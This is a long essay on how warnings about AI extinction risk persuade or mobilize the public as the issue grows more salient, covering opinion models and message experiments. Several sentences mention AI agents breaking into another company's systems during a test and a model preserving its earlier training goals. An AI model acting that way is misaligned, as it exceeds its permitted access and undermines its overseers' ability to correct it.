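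The speaker also looks odd when nobody the listener trusts has mentioned the danger, and doubting the speaker is easier than assessing the argument. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the movement may need a broader base to get what it wants. After a March protest outside the offices of Anthropic, an AI company, AI-generated coverage showed a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone.

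A bad first impression can last. The advocate who wrote in early 2025 opposed holding street protests too soon because many people would then first encounter the idea through "those crazy fringe protestors". Some commenters replied that there was no evidence of a backlash and that large protests grow out of small ones. Both sides relied mostly on examples from other movements, which can't establish how a protest affects someone who has never heard of AI risk.

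People who warn that a disaster is close lose credibility if it doesn't happen, and their audience may discount the next warning, even if the danger has grown.

Familiarity should ease the first two problems. An advocate in autumn 2026 could mention loss of control without starting from scratch, and heads of AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, so raising the subject no longer made a speaker seem eccentric. The effect on first impressions is mixed, because people who already have a bad impression may be harder to win over than people who have none. Advocates can also lose credibility more easily, since a larger audience remembers their predictions. Familiarity brings new problems too, as opponents start to reply, party leaders take sides, and some people get tired of the subject.

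### Reception and acceptance

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the best-known account of how political messages change opinion. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, people first receive a message, meaning they encounter and understand it, and then accept or reject it. When an interviewer later asks for their opinion, they put an answer together from a sample of the ideas they have accepted, because they rarely have a fixed opinion to report. Ideas that came to mind recently are the most likely to be in the sample.

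As *John Zaller's RAS Model* summarizes the premises, people who engage more with an issue receive more messages about it. But people resist a message only if they know enough to see that it conflicts with their existing leanings, and engaged people are more likely to know this. Engagement therefore makes reception more likely and acceptance less likely. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is

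P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received).

The invented figures below show the result for a message that conflicts with the audience's leanings. "Quiet" means the message gets little coverage, and "loud" means it gets a lot.

| Attention to politics | Accept, if received | Receive when quiet | Change when quiet | Receive when loud | Change when loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 10% | 6% | 60% | 36% |
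| Middle | 40% | 50% | 20% | 90% | 36% |
| High | 10% | 90% | 9% | 95% | 10% |

When a message gets little coverage, moderately attentive people change their views most, because few inattentive people hear it and attentive people reject it. More coverage multiplies the effect on inattentive people by six but makes almost no difference to attentive people, who would have heard the message anyway.

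Zaller's model therefore predicts that as AI becomes more salient, the best opportunities for persuasion will spread from people who pay moderate attention to politics to people who pay very little. It also predicts that acceptance can fall while reception rises, because people learn from coverage which political side a message belongs to. If acceptance in the moderate-attention group fell from 40% to 20%, only 18% of the group would change their opinion under heavy coverage, slightly fewer than under light coverage.

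*Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) extended the two-step account to citizens who receive two opposing streams of messages. This version fits AI in 2026 better, because warnings now compete with messages about medical progress and the race with China. An advocate who doubles the number of warnings may gain nothing if opponents double their messages too.

When AI is in the news, more of the ideas that people sample when they answer a poll will be about AI, so their answers can shift even if they have accepted no new ideas. Such a shift should fade along with the coverage.

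### Pretreatment

Pretreatment is exposure to a message in ordinary life before an experiment or campaign delivers it. An experimenter might show half the participants a warning about AI to measure the effect of hearing it. If most participants had already heard the warning, the experiment mostly measures the effect of hearing it again. That effect can be close to zero even if the warning changed many minds the first time. Experiments may therefore find the smallest effects when messages are having the largest effects outside the laboratory.

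*Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (Druckman and Leeper, 2012) reports two studies, one that controlled what participants encountered before the experiment and one in which the earlier exposure occurred naturally. It found that events before an experiment can affect its results. It also suggests that the public may contain two groups, one that reacts to new messages and a "dogmatic" one that keeps the opinion it has, in which case an average across both would describe neither well.

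If pretreatment applies to AI warnings, the measured effect of a standard warning should shrink as more people hear it in daily life. A weak result in a 2026 test could mean that the message is poor, or that it had already changed participants' views before the test began. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking participants beforehand what they have heard, or by testing an argument that has not yet circulated.

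People's own experience of AI also affects how they respond to a message. One commenter on the 2025 post described workers whose bosses made them use AI tools in ways that didn't work, then held them partly responsible for the failures. These workers disliked AI, but they reacted badly when they heard it was improving quickly, because that sounded like something their boss would say. Such experience can make people more likely to accept one part of the argument about AI risk and reject another.

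### An invented example of persuasion and mobilization

The following figures are invented, except that 7% and 34% match the Existential Risk Observatory's awareness figures for December 2022 and August 2026. Suppose that a message moves people who have never heard the argument by 8 percentage points and people who have heard it by 2. If a share *e* of the audience has already heard it, the average effect is

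8 × (1 − *e*) + 2 × *e* = 8 − 6*e*.

Suppose also that some of the people it persuades then act, for example by joining a group or calling a legislator. In this example, the share of persuaded people who act rises linearly, from 1% when 7% of the audience has heard the argument to 3% when 80% has.

| Already exposed | Average effect (points) | Persuaded per 10,000 recipients | Share of these who act | New activists |
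|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7.6 | 758 | 1.0% | about 8 |
| 34% | 6.0 | 596 | 1.7% | about 10 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 320 | 3.0% | about 10 |

Persuasion falls by more than half, but the campaign recruits more activists at the end than at the start. A campaign that tracked only opinion change would conclude that its message had stopped working. Under these assumptions, recruitment peaks at about 11 activists, when roughly half the audience has heard the argument.

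In this example, the message still moves unexposed people by 8 points, so a campaign that could find them would do as well as before. The people who had already heard the argument may have changed their minds the first time, in which case total support has risen.

The rise in activism depends on the share who act. This share could grow with salience, because people have more groups to join and see others taking part, but some may decide that a popular cause doesn't need their help. With 80% of the audience exposed, the share who act has to reach about 2.4% to match the number of activists at the start. The result also depends on the message still having some effect on people who have already heard it. If it has none, 10,000 recipients yield only about 5 activists, even at the 3% rate. Trials of AI messages can replace the 8 and the 2 with measured values, but measuring the share who act requires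 following people after the trial ends.

The Observatory's 34% probably understates how many people have heard the claim, because many who have heard it will not think of it when asked.

### Competing frames

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes. An advocate can present the same proposal to regulate AI as a way to protect jobs, protect children or prevent extinction, and an opponent can present it as a policy that would help China.

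Most early experiments on framing showed each participant one frame. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) studied what happens when frames compete. Its participants were adults and college students, and its two topics were the management of urban growth and the right of an extremist group to hold a rally. Different groups read different combinations of frames, which varied in strength, number and whether they all favored one side. A strong frame was one that people found persuasive, such as public safety as a reason to stop the rally.

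A frame's strength mattered more than how often participants saw it. Competition between frames changed their influence but didn't eliminate it. Two strong opposing frames tended to offset each other, while a weak frame did little against a strong one and could even push people toward the other side. People can probably tell when one side's argument is weaker if they see both.

While AI risk was obscure, an advocate's frame often went unchallenged. As the topic gets more attention, opponents have more reason to reply, so a test that shows participants only the warning will increasingly overstate its effect in practice. A better test would show each message with the reply it is likely to get. Frames that shock an audience but are easy to rebut should lose the most persuasive power when opponents reply.

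In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman showed people competing messages either together or days or weeks apart. Messages that arrived together largely canceled each other out. When they arrived separately, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message gave more weight to that one. An early advantage therefore lasts among people who think the issue through, but advocates have to keep returning to the subject with everyone else.

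### Elite cues and party sorting

An elite cue is a signal from a party, politician or other known figure that shows followers which position to take. Cues save effort because a voter who has no time to study AI regulation can adopt the position of a leader she trusts on other subjects. When enough people on both sides do this, opinions on an issue split along party lines, even if the issue has no obvious connection to the parties' earlier disagreements.

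Sorting is strongest among well-informed people. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) used a 2008 survey of registered voters to show that unrelated opinions can be closely linked. Among the best-informed quarter, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. Cues from party leaders are a plausible explanation, since a view on the war doesn't imply one on the climate. Zaller acknowledges that such data can't rule out other explanations, such as shared values that lead people to both opinions.

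Under this mechanism, the parties should move apart as AI becomes more salient and politicians take clearer positions, with the most attentive voters moving first. A warning could then gain support in one party and lose it in the other, leaving average support unchanged. Party division over climate change is the precedent that AI safety advocates most often fear. By autumn 2026, there were some signs that opinion on AI was dividing by party, since Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate the risk of extinction as high. But party gaps can have other causes, and the cues were mixed. President Trump resisted a slowdown that heads of AI companies wanted, while data centers were unpopular with supporters of both parties.

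Party cues may also matter less than polls suggest. Zaller reports that the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found some of the best evidence that presidents and candidates can persuade their supporters to adopt their positions. Lenz also found that these supporters gave those positions little weight when they voted. A party leader's endorsement could therefore raise support for AI safety in polls, and a leader's opposition could lower it, without changing many votes.

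By 2012 Zaller thought his model remained sound but his book had exaggerated the power of elites. Some opinions, such as hatred of taxes, resist their influence. Politicians also choose their positions partly by guessing what the public will want, including opinions that polls don't yet show. President Kennedy, for example, believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls showed no such strong commitment. Party leaders could likewise respond to a widespread dislike of uncontrolled AI before trying to change public opinion.

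In his later account, Zaller also gives more weight to "issue publics", groups of citizens with strong opinions on one narrow subject. As AI risk becomes more salient, its issue public might grow even if the typical voter still cared mainly about prices. This would look like failure in a poll of national priorities, but the group could still matter to a party building a coalition.

### Repetition and fatigue

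Hearing a claim several times can make it more believable, because familiar statements seem truer than new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Some advocates expect it to help them even when news coverage is skeptical, since a report that dismisses the claim that AI could cause extinction still repeats it.

In *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, Cacioppo and Petty (1979) had students listen to the same message one, three or five times in a row. Agreement rose with a few repetitions, then fell with more. The number of objections in the students' comments fell at first, then rose. The first repetitions probably helped them understand the argument, while the later ones gave them time to find fault with it or get bored.

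Nobody hears about AI risk five times in a row in identical words, so the turning point in the experiment can't be used to estimate how many news stories are too many. The pattern does suggest that repetition is most useful while people are still working out what the claim is, and that once they understand it, a message needs to contain something new. People hear from advocates, companies and journalists, so fatigue could also set in without any one campaign repeating itself. Downs's account of boredom in the issue-attention cycle describes the same process for a whole country.

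### The "crying wolf" objection

In 2023, when experts' warnings about extinction were receiving wide coverage for the first time, some people who shared the concern worried that the warnings had gained public attention too early. They thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. By 2028, on this view, the public would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe. The warnings would look silly, the politicians who had repeated them would be embarrassed, and advocates would have lost their credibility just as the real danger approached.

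The usual reply was that progress in AI would keep the public concerned. If systems continued to do surprising things, a decade without a disaster would not make the warnings look foolish. Skeptics answered that impressive systems could instead reassure people, because those who use a technology every day without being harmed may conclude that it is safe.

The evidence by autumn 2026 favored the reply. AI had kept improving, awareness of the extinction risk had grown, and AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. There was no sign that people had dismissed the subject because the warnings of 2023 had not come true. But the objection was about what happens over ten years or more, and only three had passed. Warnings also now reach a larger audience, so more people would be disappointed if they proved premature.

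The objection applies most to predictions with dates. A statement that AI could cause extinction by 2030 will look wrong to the public if 2030 passes without incident. Saying instead that nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, and that preparation takes years, avoids this problem, but the message is less urgent and journalists may shorten it until the uncertainty disappears. Full confirmation of an extinction warning would also come too late to restore anyone's credibility, so advocates can build a record only by correctly predicting smaller events, such as systems escaping tests.

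### The claim that persuading informed audiences is nearly worthless

The advocate who wrote in early 2025 argued that three audiences were no longer worth trying to persuade: machine learning researchers and academics, US policymakers, and people who argue about AI online. Those who cared had already made up their minds, so further effort would have "~no value". In this account, persuasion works best on people who know little about the subject, and a failed attempt makes the next one harder because it leaves the listener better informed. With people who know the subject well, presenting it differently works better than trying to change their beliefs.

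Zaller's model and pretreatment both suggest that messages may persuade informed people less. Informed people can see what a message implies and resist it, and they have already heard the standard version. In election campaigns, the effect can be as low as zero. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on whom people chose in general elections. Nine new experiments of their own also averaged zero. Voters in these elections already have a lot of information, but they also have party loyalties, and the average doesn't separate the two causes.

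*When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) reports four survey experiments conducted during the 2020 presidential election, with 113,742 participants and 291 messages. Voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about, and messages that contained more information were more persuasive. Some voters even turned against their own party's candidate. These results suggest that party loyalty is not the only obstacle to persuasion. *When information about candidates persuades voters* (Grossman), an interview with Kalla, gives the example of Joe Biden, about whom specific information was especially effective.

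These results suggest that a message's effect depends on whether it is new to the audience. An expert who has heard every argument about AI risk can still learn from a new test result. One commenter made this point in reply to the 2025 post, saying that machine learning researchers were updating their views all the time. Demonstrations of misbehavior had so far differed from the real danger in several ways. In one well-known case, a model weakly preserved the goals of its earlier training, and only after researchers had carefully designed the prompts. The commenter expected evidence from AI systems to become more informative as the systems came to resemble the dangerous ones more closely. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was evidence of this newer kind, whatever researchers concluded from it.

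Small effects on informed people can also add up. In the invented example, when 80% of the audience has already heard the argument, that group makes up half of the people the message persuades. Persuading one regulator or company executive may matter more than persuading thousands of other people, so the effort can be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds.

Advocates also disagree about how many people are informed. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) says that most laypeople and policymakers have not heard of extinction risks from AI, and that policy organizations wrongly treat persuasion as the main obstacle. Alfour started the advocacy group ControlAI's campaign to inform lawmakers directly. In July 2026 another advocate estimated, in *The bottleneck is political will not research*, that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never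 had a serious conversation about the risk. Both advocates want more outreach, and the second claim is a personal estimate, not a survey result. But a politician who has read headlines about extinction may never have heard the reasons behind them.

The claim is therefore about right for repeating familiar arguments to people who have considered and rejected them, but wrong for presenting new evidence. It can't justify neglecting policymakers as a group unless someone shows that most of them know the arguments.

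### The claim that attention must come first and nuance later

Some advocates think the public first needs a short, frightening message that makes people care, and only then will listen to probabilities and competing scenarios. They often cite *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book whose title states its conclusion. They complain that other people in AI safety weakened its impact by qualifying its message in public, which left most people thinking the subject was complicated and perhaps less worrying than it had seemed.

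Zaller's model supports the first half of the argument. People can't accept a message they never receive, and receiving a message includes understanding it, so a long, heavily qualified explanation will fail with most of the audience. The sampling stage also favors short messages that are easy to recall when somebody asks about AI.

The plan is weakest at its second stage. It relies on the audience waiting for the nuance, but opponents can reply as soon as a warning gets attention. If the warning exaggerates, they can attack the exaggeration and ignore the rest. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that a weak claim facing a strong reply may do harm. Party leaders may also have told their followers what to think by the time the fuller explanation arrives. People who thought carefully about the first message are the hardest to correct because they give more weight to what they heard earlier.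 People who paid little attention to it are easier to reach later, but by then its effect may have faded.

People also become familiar with a topic at different times. A message in the national news reaches people who have never heard of the risk, people who already know about it, and experts who will judge whether the speaker is reliable. A speaker who exaggerates for the first group can lose the trust of the other two.

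Much of the dispute comes from confusing brevity with exaggeration. "Companies are building systems they don't know how to control" is short and alarming, and its supporters can defend it without weakening it. "AI will kill everyone by 2030" is just as short, but it commits the speaker to a date and a certainty that few experts would defend. A campaign can leave out most of the detail at first, as long as the detail won't contradict what it has already said.

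## What experiments with AI-risk messages have found

Researchers have tested how warnings about AI affect people's beliefs, policy preferences and actions. Beliefs are what people think is true, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Policy preferences are what they want the government to do. Actions are what they do themselves, such as signing a petition, although most studies only ask whether people would be willing to act. Advocates often cite a result for one of these outcomes as if it applied to all three, so the same few studies can be used to support opposite advice.

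### Effects on belief

The largest test is *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

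Critics of extinction warnings had argued that the warnings distract people from harms such as biased algorithms, and this result is good evidence against that claim. However, people can become more concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about another, so a question like Gallup's, which lets them name only one or two problems, would be a harder test. The experiments also tested only brief exposure to headlines, while any distraction in real life would probably come from months of coverage.

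Longer texts can also change beliefs in a single sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little sign that it does. They also gave a separate "Doomsday" group excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Of the 100 Americans in this group, 97 passed a reading test and stayed in the analysis.

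After reading, the Doomsday group viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change than no change. The factors were about 147,000 for effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These figures show the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, and the evidence favored no change in views about AI replacing workers.

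The finding on safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read, so some of the shift could come from the change in questions. The question about society was the same both times. The analysis only compared the Doomsday group's answers before and after reading. Comparing that group with the people who read neutral articles would have removed much of the doubt.

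A live event modestly raised attendees' average estimate of AI risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. About a third raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest didn't change it.

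These attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no control group, and people may have given higher estimates because they had just heard a speaker argue for them. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so the result could be too high if unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early or skip the second one. Soares has a stake in the result, though the paper acknowledges most of these weaknesses.

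How a writer tells a story may matter as much as which danger it describes. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who rated their concern before and after reading stories of AI harm. Stories with an identifiable victim raised concern most. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only hypothetical one; the rest came from news reports. People can therefore respond strongly to a danger that hasn't happened yet, although one story can't show which of its features made it compelling.

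### Effects on policy preferences

The most informative study of policy preferences is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. About 3,300 participants read no message, and the others read one of three statements by an invented politician. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic statement, warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one.

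Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions. Among those given no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how each statement changed those shares.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
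| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than its results. Only the two statements with good news reduced willingness to sign. The pessimistic one, which is closest to what a campaigner would say, had the largest effect on policy preferences and no clear effect on willingness to sign. Reassurance that somebody was already dealing with the problem can't fully explain the difference, because all three statements ended with the politician promising to act. The pessimistic statement was about jobs, so the experiment can't show what effect a politician's warning about extinction would have.

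The effects on policy preferences were no longer detectable when Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. A follow-up of that size would probably miss a difference of less than five points between two groups, so it could have missed a 6.7-point effect that had shrunk by half. Even so, campaigners have no reason, based on this follow-up, to expect the effect of a single message to last.

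The economist Abel Brodeur tested messages about AI's environmental impact in a randomized experiment with 2,142 people. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidizing AI adoption. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them, which is mildly encouraging for campaigns without famous spokespeople.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends concrete examples of present harm, especially to marginalized communities, and messages that emphasize the people who design and run AI systems. The institute included 8,255 people in its research and chose its frames with advice from groups working on AI "for the public interest". It says it wants people to see AI regulation as a matter of social justice. A frame can achieve that without increasing support for limits on the most powerful systems.

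### Effects on action

Nearly 43% of all participants in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The gap may be partly because the polling company didn't allow a link to the petition until the final screen. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statement each person had read, so they could measure how the statements affected willingness to sign, but not actual signing.

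Effects on rare actions are hard to detect even with better records. An experiment would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in signing from 3% to 4%, but each of the three statements went to about 2,700 people.

The study that advocates cite most often for the view that extinction doesn't mobilize people is a survey of which messages people find compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using maximum difference scaling. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. The survey didn't measure whether the messages led people to act or changed their willingness to act.

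Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which performed the most consistently. Existential risk scored lowest on average, ranking last or second-to-last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The low average for mental health came largely from a single message about AI as a therapist, so a theme's score can depend heavily on how well written its three messages are.

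The method is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works. If three messages raised petition signing by 10, 9 and 8 points, respondents might well call the third the least compelling every time, although it works nearly as well as the first. The ranking would look the same if the effects were 1, 0 and −1. The study had no control group to tell these cases apart. Its focus groups also cast doubt on jobs as a way to mobilize people, because participants cared about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

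The paper has two authors from the Seismic Foundation and one from Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns. It argues for the kind of outreach these organizations do, though this doesn't invalidate the data.

The British research group Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action. In its randomized trial of March 2026, 3,467 British adults read arguments about 11 harms from AI. According to the group's account in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act and extinction came last. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

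The index compares the arguments but doesn't show how many people each one persuaded. The petition total doesn't either, because it combines participants who read different arguments. If each person read one argument, about 315 people read each, and a gap of less than seven percentage points between two arguments' signing rates could easily be chance. The difference between first and last place is probably real, but the order in the middle may be due to chance.

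Social Change Lab also has ties to campaigns. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it said it wanted to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, and over a third of the grants that fund made in 2026 went to campaigns about AI and data centers. The ZNetwork article that reports the trial also includes an appeal for foundations to fund campaigns against data centers. The trial was randomized and preregistered (its analysis plan was filed publicly in advance), which offers some protection against bias, but the choice and wording of the 11 arguments could still have favored one of them.

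The two rankings also depend on which subjects the researchers tested. Environmental harm ranked first in Britain, but Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test it. Children ranked second in the American study, but the British trial had no argument about children and AI companions. Together the studies support the claim that extinction, at least as these researchers worded it, is a poor choice for getting the general public to act, but they don't establish which subject is best.

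### Why a frame can win on one outcome and lose on another

A message can change a belief by convincing people that something is true, but to change a policy preference it must also persuade them that government can do something about it. People will act only if they have an opportunity and a reason to think that taking part will matter. Those who oppose a proposed data center can speak at a public hearing, and officials can refuse the permit, but someone who has just become worried about extinction has no obvious place to take that concern.

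A message that convinces more people can still produce fewer activists. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extinction message convinces 12 more people in every 100 and one in 20 of them acts, while a data center message convinces only 5 more but one in five of them acts. The extinction message produces 0.6 activists per 100 people, and the data center message produces 1. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, outcomes did move in opposite directions: the balanced statement raised demand for intervention but reduced willingness to sign a petition.

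Emotions may be part of the explanation. In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety were. The trial randomized arguments, not emotions, so people inclined to protest may simply get angry more easily. But experiments by Stantcheva, Algan and colleagues found that anger influences views on policies such as trade, immigration and climate much more than fear does. An electricity bill or a secret deal with a developer gives people someone to be angry with. Extinction warnings can do that too if they describe companies' decisions, but many describe only the danger.

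A message's effect also depends on how much effort the action takes. In an international test of climate messages, frightening facts increased willingness to share information on social media the most, but no message increased tree planting, which took more work, and several reduced it. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people and found that emphasizing social relevance worked best for getting them to share news articles. A campaign that chooses its message by how often people share it could easily choose the wrong one for getting people to attend a public meeting.

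### The dispute over which danger to mention first

Those who want to open with everyday harms argue that most people find extinction hard to engage with. Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons: people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They propose building public pressure around jobs and children, then using it to win structural measures that also reduce the risk of extinction.

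The third reason fits the evidence better than the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction in the same test. The nerve agent story raised concern more than reports of real harms did. The paper says *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public because many viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, the problem with extinction messages is more that they are abstract than that they remind people of death, and a better story could make them less abstract.

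Some advocates also compare how many people different campaigns attract. A march in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and *One year of PauseAI UK* says that half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms. The low turnout therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a message about extinction.

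Supporters of opening with extinction can point out that it is what they are worried about and that it leads directly to the policy they want. Blocking a data center in one town may only move it to another, and banning chatbots for children doesn't restrict the training of more powerful systems. ControlAI has also used extinction warnings to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. But a private meeting with a legislator is very different from a leaflet or an online message, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have signed up after hearing about jobs instead.

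The argument for emphasizing everyday harms also depends on concern about one harm growing into support for broader rules. There is a partial precedent in Britain, where the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful content on social media, helped lead to the Online Safety Act. The Act's duties went well beyond the content in her case and now cover AI chatbots, but they still concern harm to users. None of the message experiments tests whether people who first engage with AI issues through concerns about jobs, children or data centers become more willing to support limits on advanced AI. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning each person one opening message, then asking a month later about a specific rule against building systems that nobody can control.

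Until somebody runs that test, the evidence supports choosing an opening that suits the purpose of the message. Everyday harms are the better choice for filling a public meeting. Extinction or loss of control is a more direct way to explain why a treaty on advanced AI is necessary, and the results from Hoes and Gilardi suggest that raising these risks doesn't make people care less about other harms.

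### What the studies say about salience

None of these experiments was designed to measure how a message's effect changes as the public pays more attention to AI. The closest evidence comes from the Harvard event, where Kestin and Soares broke down the change in people's estimates by how much they had previously heard about the risk. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Heard or read before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
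|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, as the research on pretreatment would predict. The groups started with similar estimates, so the difference isn't simply that better-informed people had less room to move up. The expert row is very weak evidence because its 20% represents only two people. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so listeners who found the talk surprising may have concluded that they had known little beforehand. This alone could produce some of the pattern.

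The table may not be a reliable forecast. If it were, a talk would produce an average rise of 10.5 points in an audience where 60% have heard a little, 30% a moderate amount and 10% a great deal. If the shares were reversed, so that 60% had heard a great deal and 10% only a little, the rise would be 6 points. That increase in public familiarity would cut the effect of the talk by more than 40%.

That forecast could be completely wrong even if every figure in the table is accurate. Suppose the talk moves people who follow technology closely by 3 points and everyone else by 12, whether or not they have heard the argument before. If only the technology followers have heard it so far, a survey will show a 3-point change among people who know the argument and a 12-point change among the rest. Everyone then hears the argument in the news. Based on the survey, we would expect the average effect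 to fall to 3 points, but it stays the same because both groups respond as they did before.

Familiarity with AI risk also indicates different things about people at different times. Someone who knew a lot about extinction risk in March 2026 had probably sought out the information. By the autumn, a person could have learned as much from reports about the attack on Hugging Face and the president's reasons for opposing a slowdown. The few who still knew little might have been avoiding the news, which would make them unlike a curious newcomer at a Harvard book talk.

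Battiston and colleagues found that the effects they measured did not differ significantly by how much people knew about AI. Their knowledge questions tested facts, such as whether chatbots work by prediction, which only 24% of the control group knew. Someone can know that without having heard any warning about AI. Prior beliefs mattered more. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. If wider attention makes the public more pessimistic, such a warning will raise concern in fewer people.

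Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly, and by similar amounts, after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Participants may have been reacting simply to a politician raising the subject of AI. During Social Change Lab's fieldwork, participants expressed more anger about child safety in their own words during the week of peak news coverage of Grok, xAI's chatbot, producing images of people undressed. That change was too brief to show whether the trial's arguments became more or less effective that week.

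### The missing test

A direct test would repeat the same randomized experiment as public attention to AI changed. In each wave, researchers would recruit a new random sample and randomly assign people to read a warning about extinction, a warning about an everyday harm or an unrelated text, with the wording unchanged between waves. An extra group could read a version with current examples, to show whether the old message had become less persuasive or was just no longer new.

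Before reading the message, participants would name possible causes of human extinction without being shown a list, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, and say what they had heard about AI. Afterwards they would estimate the risk, give their view of a specific law and get a link to a real petition that records which message they had read. A second survey a month later would check whether the effects last. Survey waves should follow a fixed schedule, with extra ones ready to start within days of a major incident, because a study that begins only after an incident has no baseline.

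The effect in each wave is the difference between those who read the warning and those who read the unrelated text:

effect in wave *t* = average with the warning − average without it.

To interpret a change in a warning's effect, researchers need to measure concern among people who don't read it as well as those who do. If concern rises among non-readers and the gap between the two groups narrows, the public has probably absorbed the message from the news. If non-readers' concern stays flat while the gap narrows, people have more likely grown tired of the message or learned to resist it. If the gap widens, familiarity is making the message more effective. A campaign that measured only the people it contacted could confuse these three explanations.

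Cost is probably one reason why nobody has published such a test. Suppose half the public supports a law and a warning raises support by six points. Detecting that effect in one wave takes about 1,100 people in each of two groups. Detecting a fall in the effect from six points to three between two waves would take about 8,700 people in each of four groups, or roughly 35,000 in total, which is 16 times as many as the single experiment needs. Asking participants for their opinion before showing them the message would reduce the number needed, but it might also make them reluctant to change their answer.

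Even this design would randomize only the message. Public attention would still change with the economy, party positions and AI itself, so two waves could differ for many reasons besides salience. Adding more waves would help, as would running the test in several countries where AI makes the front pages at different times. Researchers could also compare towns just before and after a developer announces a data center, when local attention jumps but national politics stays much the same. This comparison would teach them more about data centers than about extinction, which has no equivalent local event.

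## How large a minority must be to change the majority

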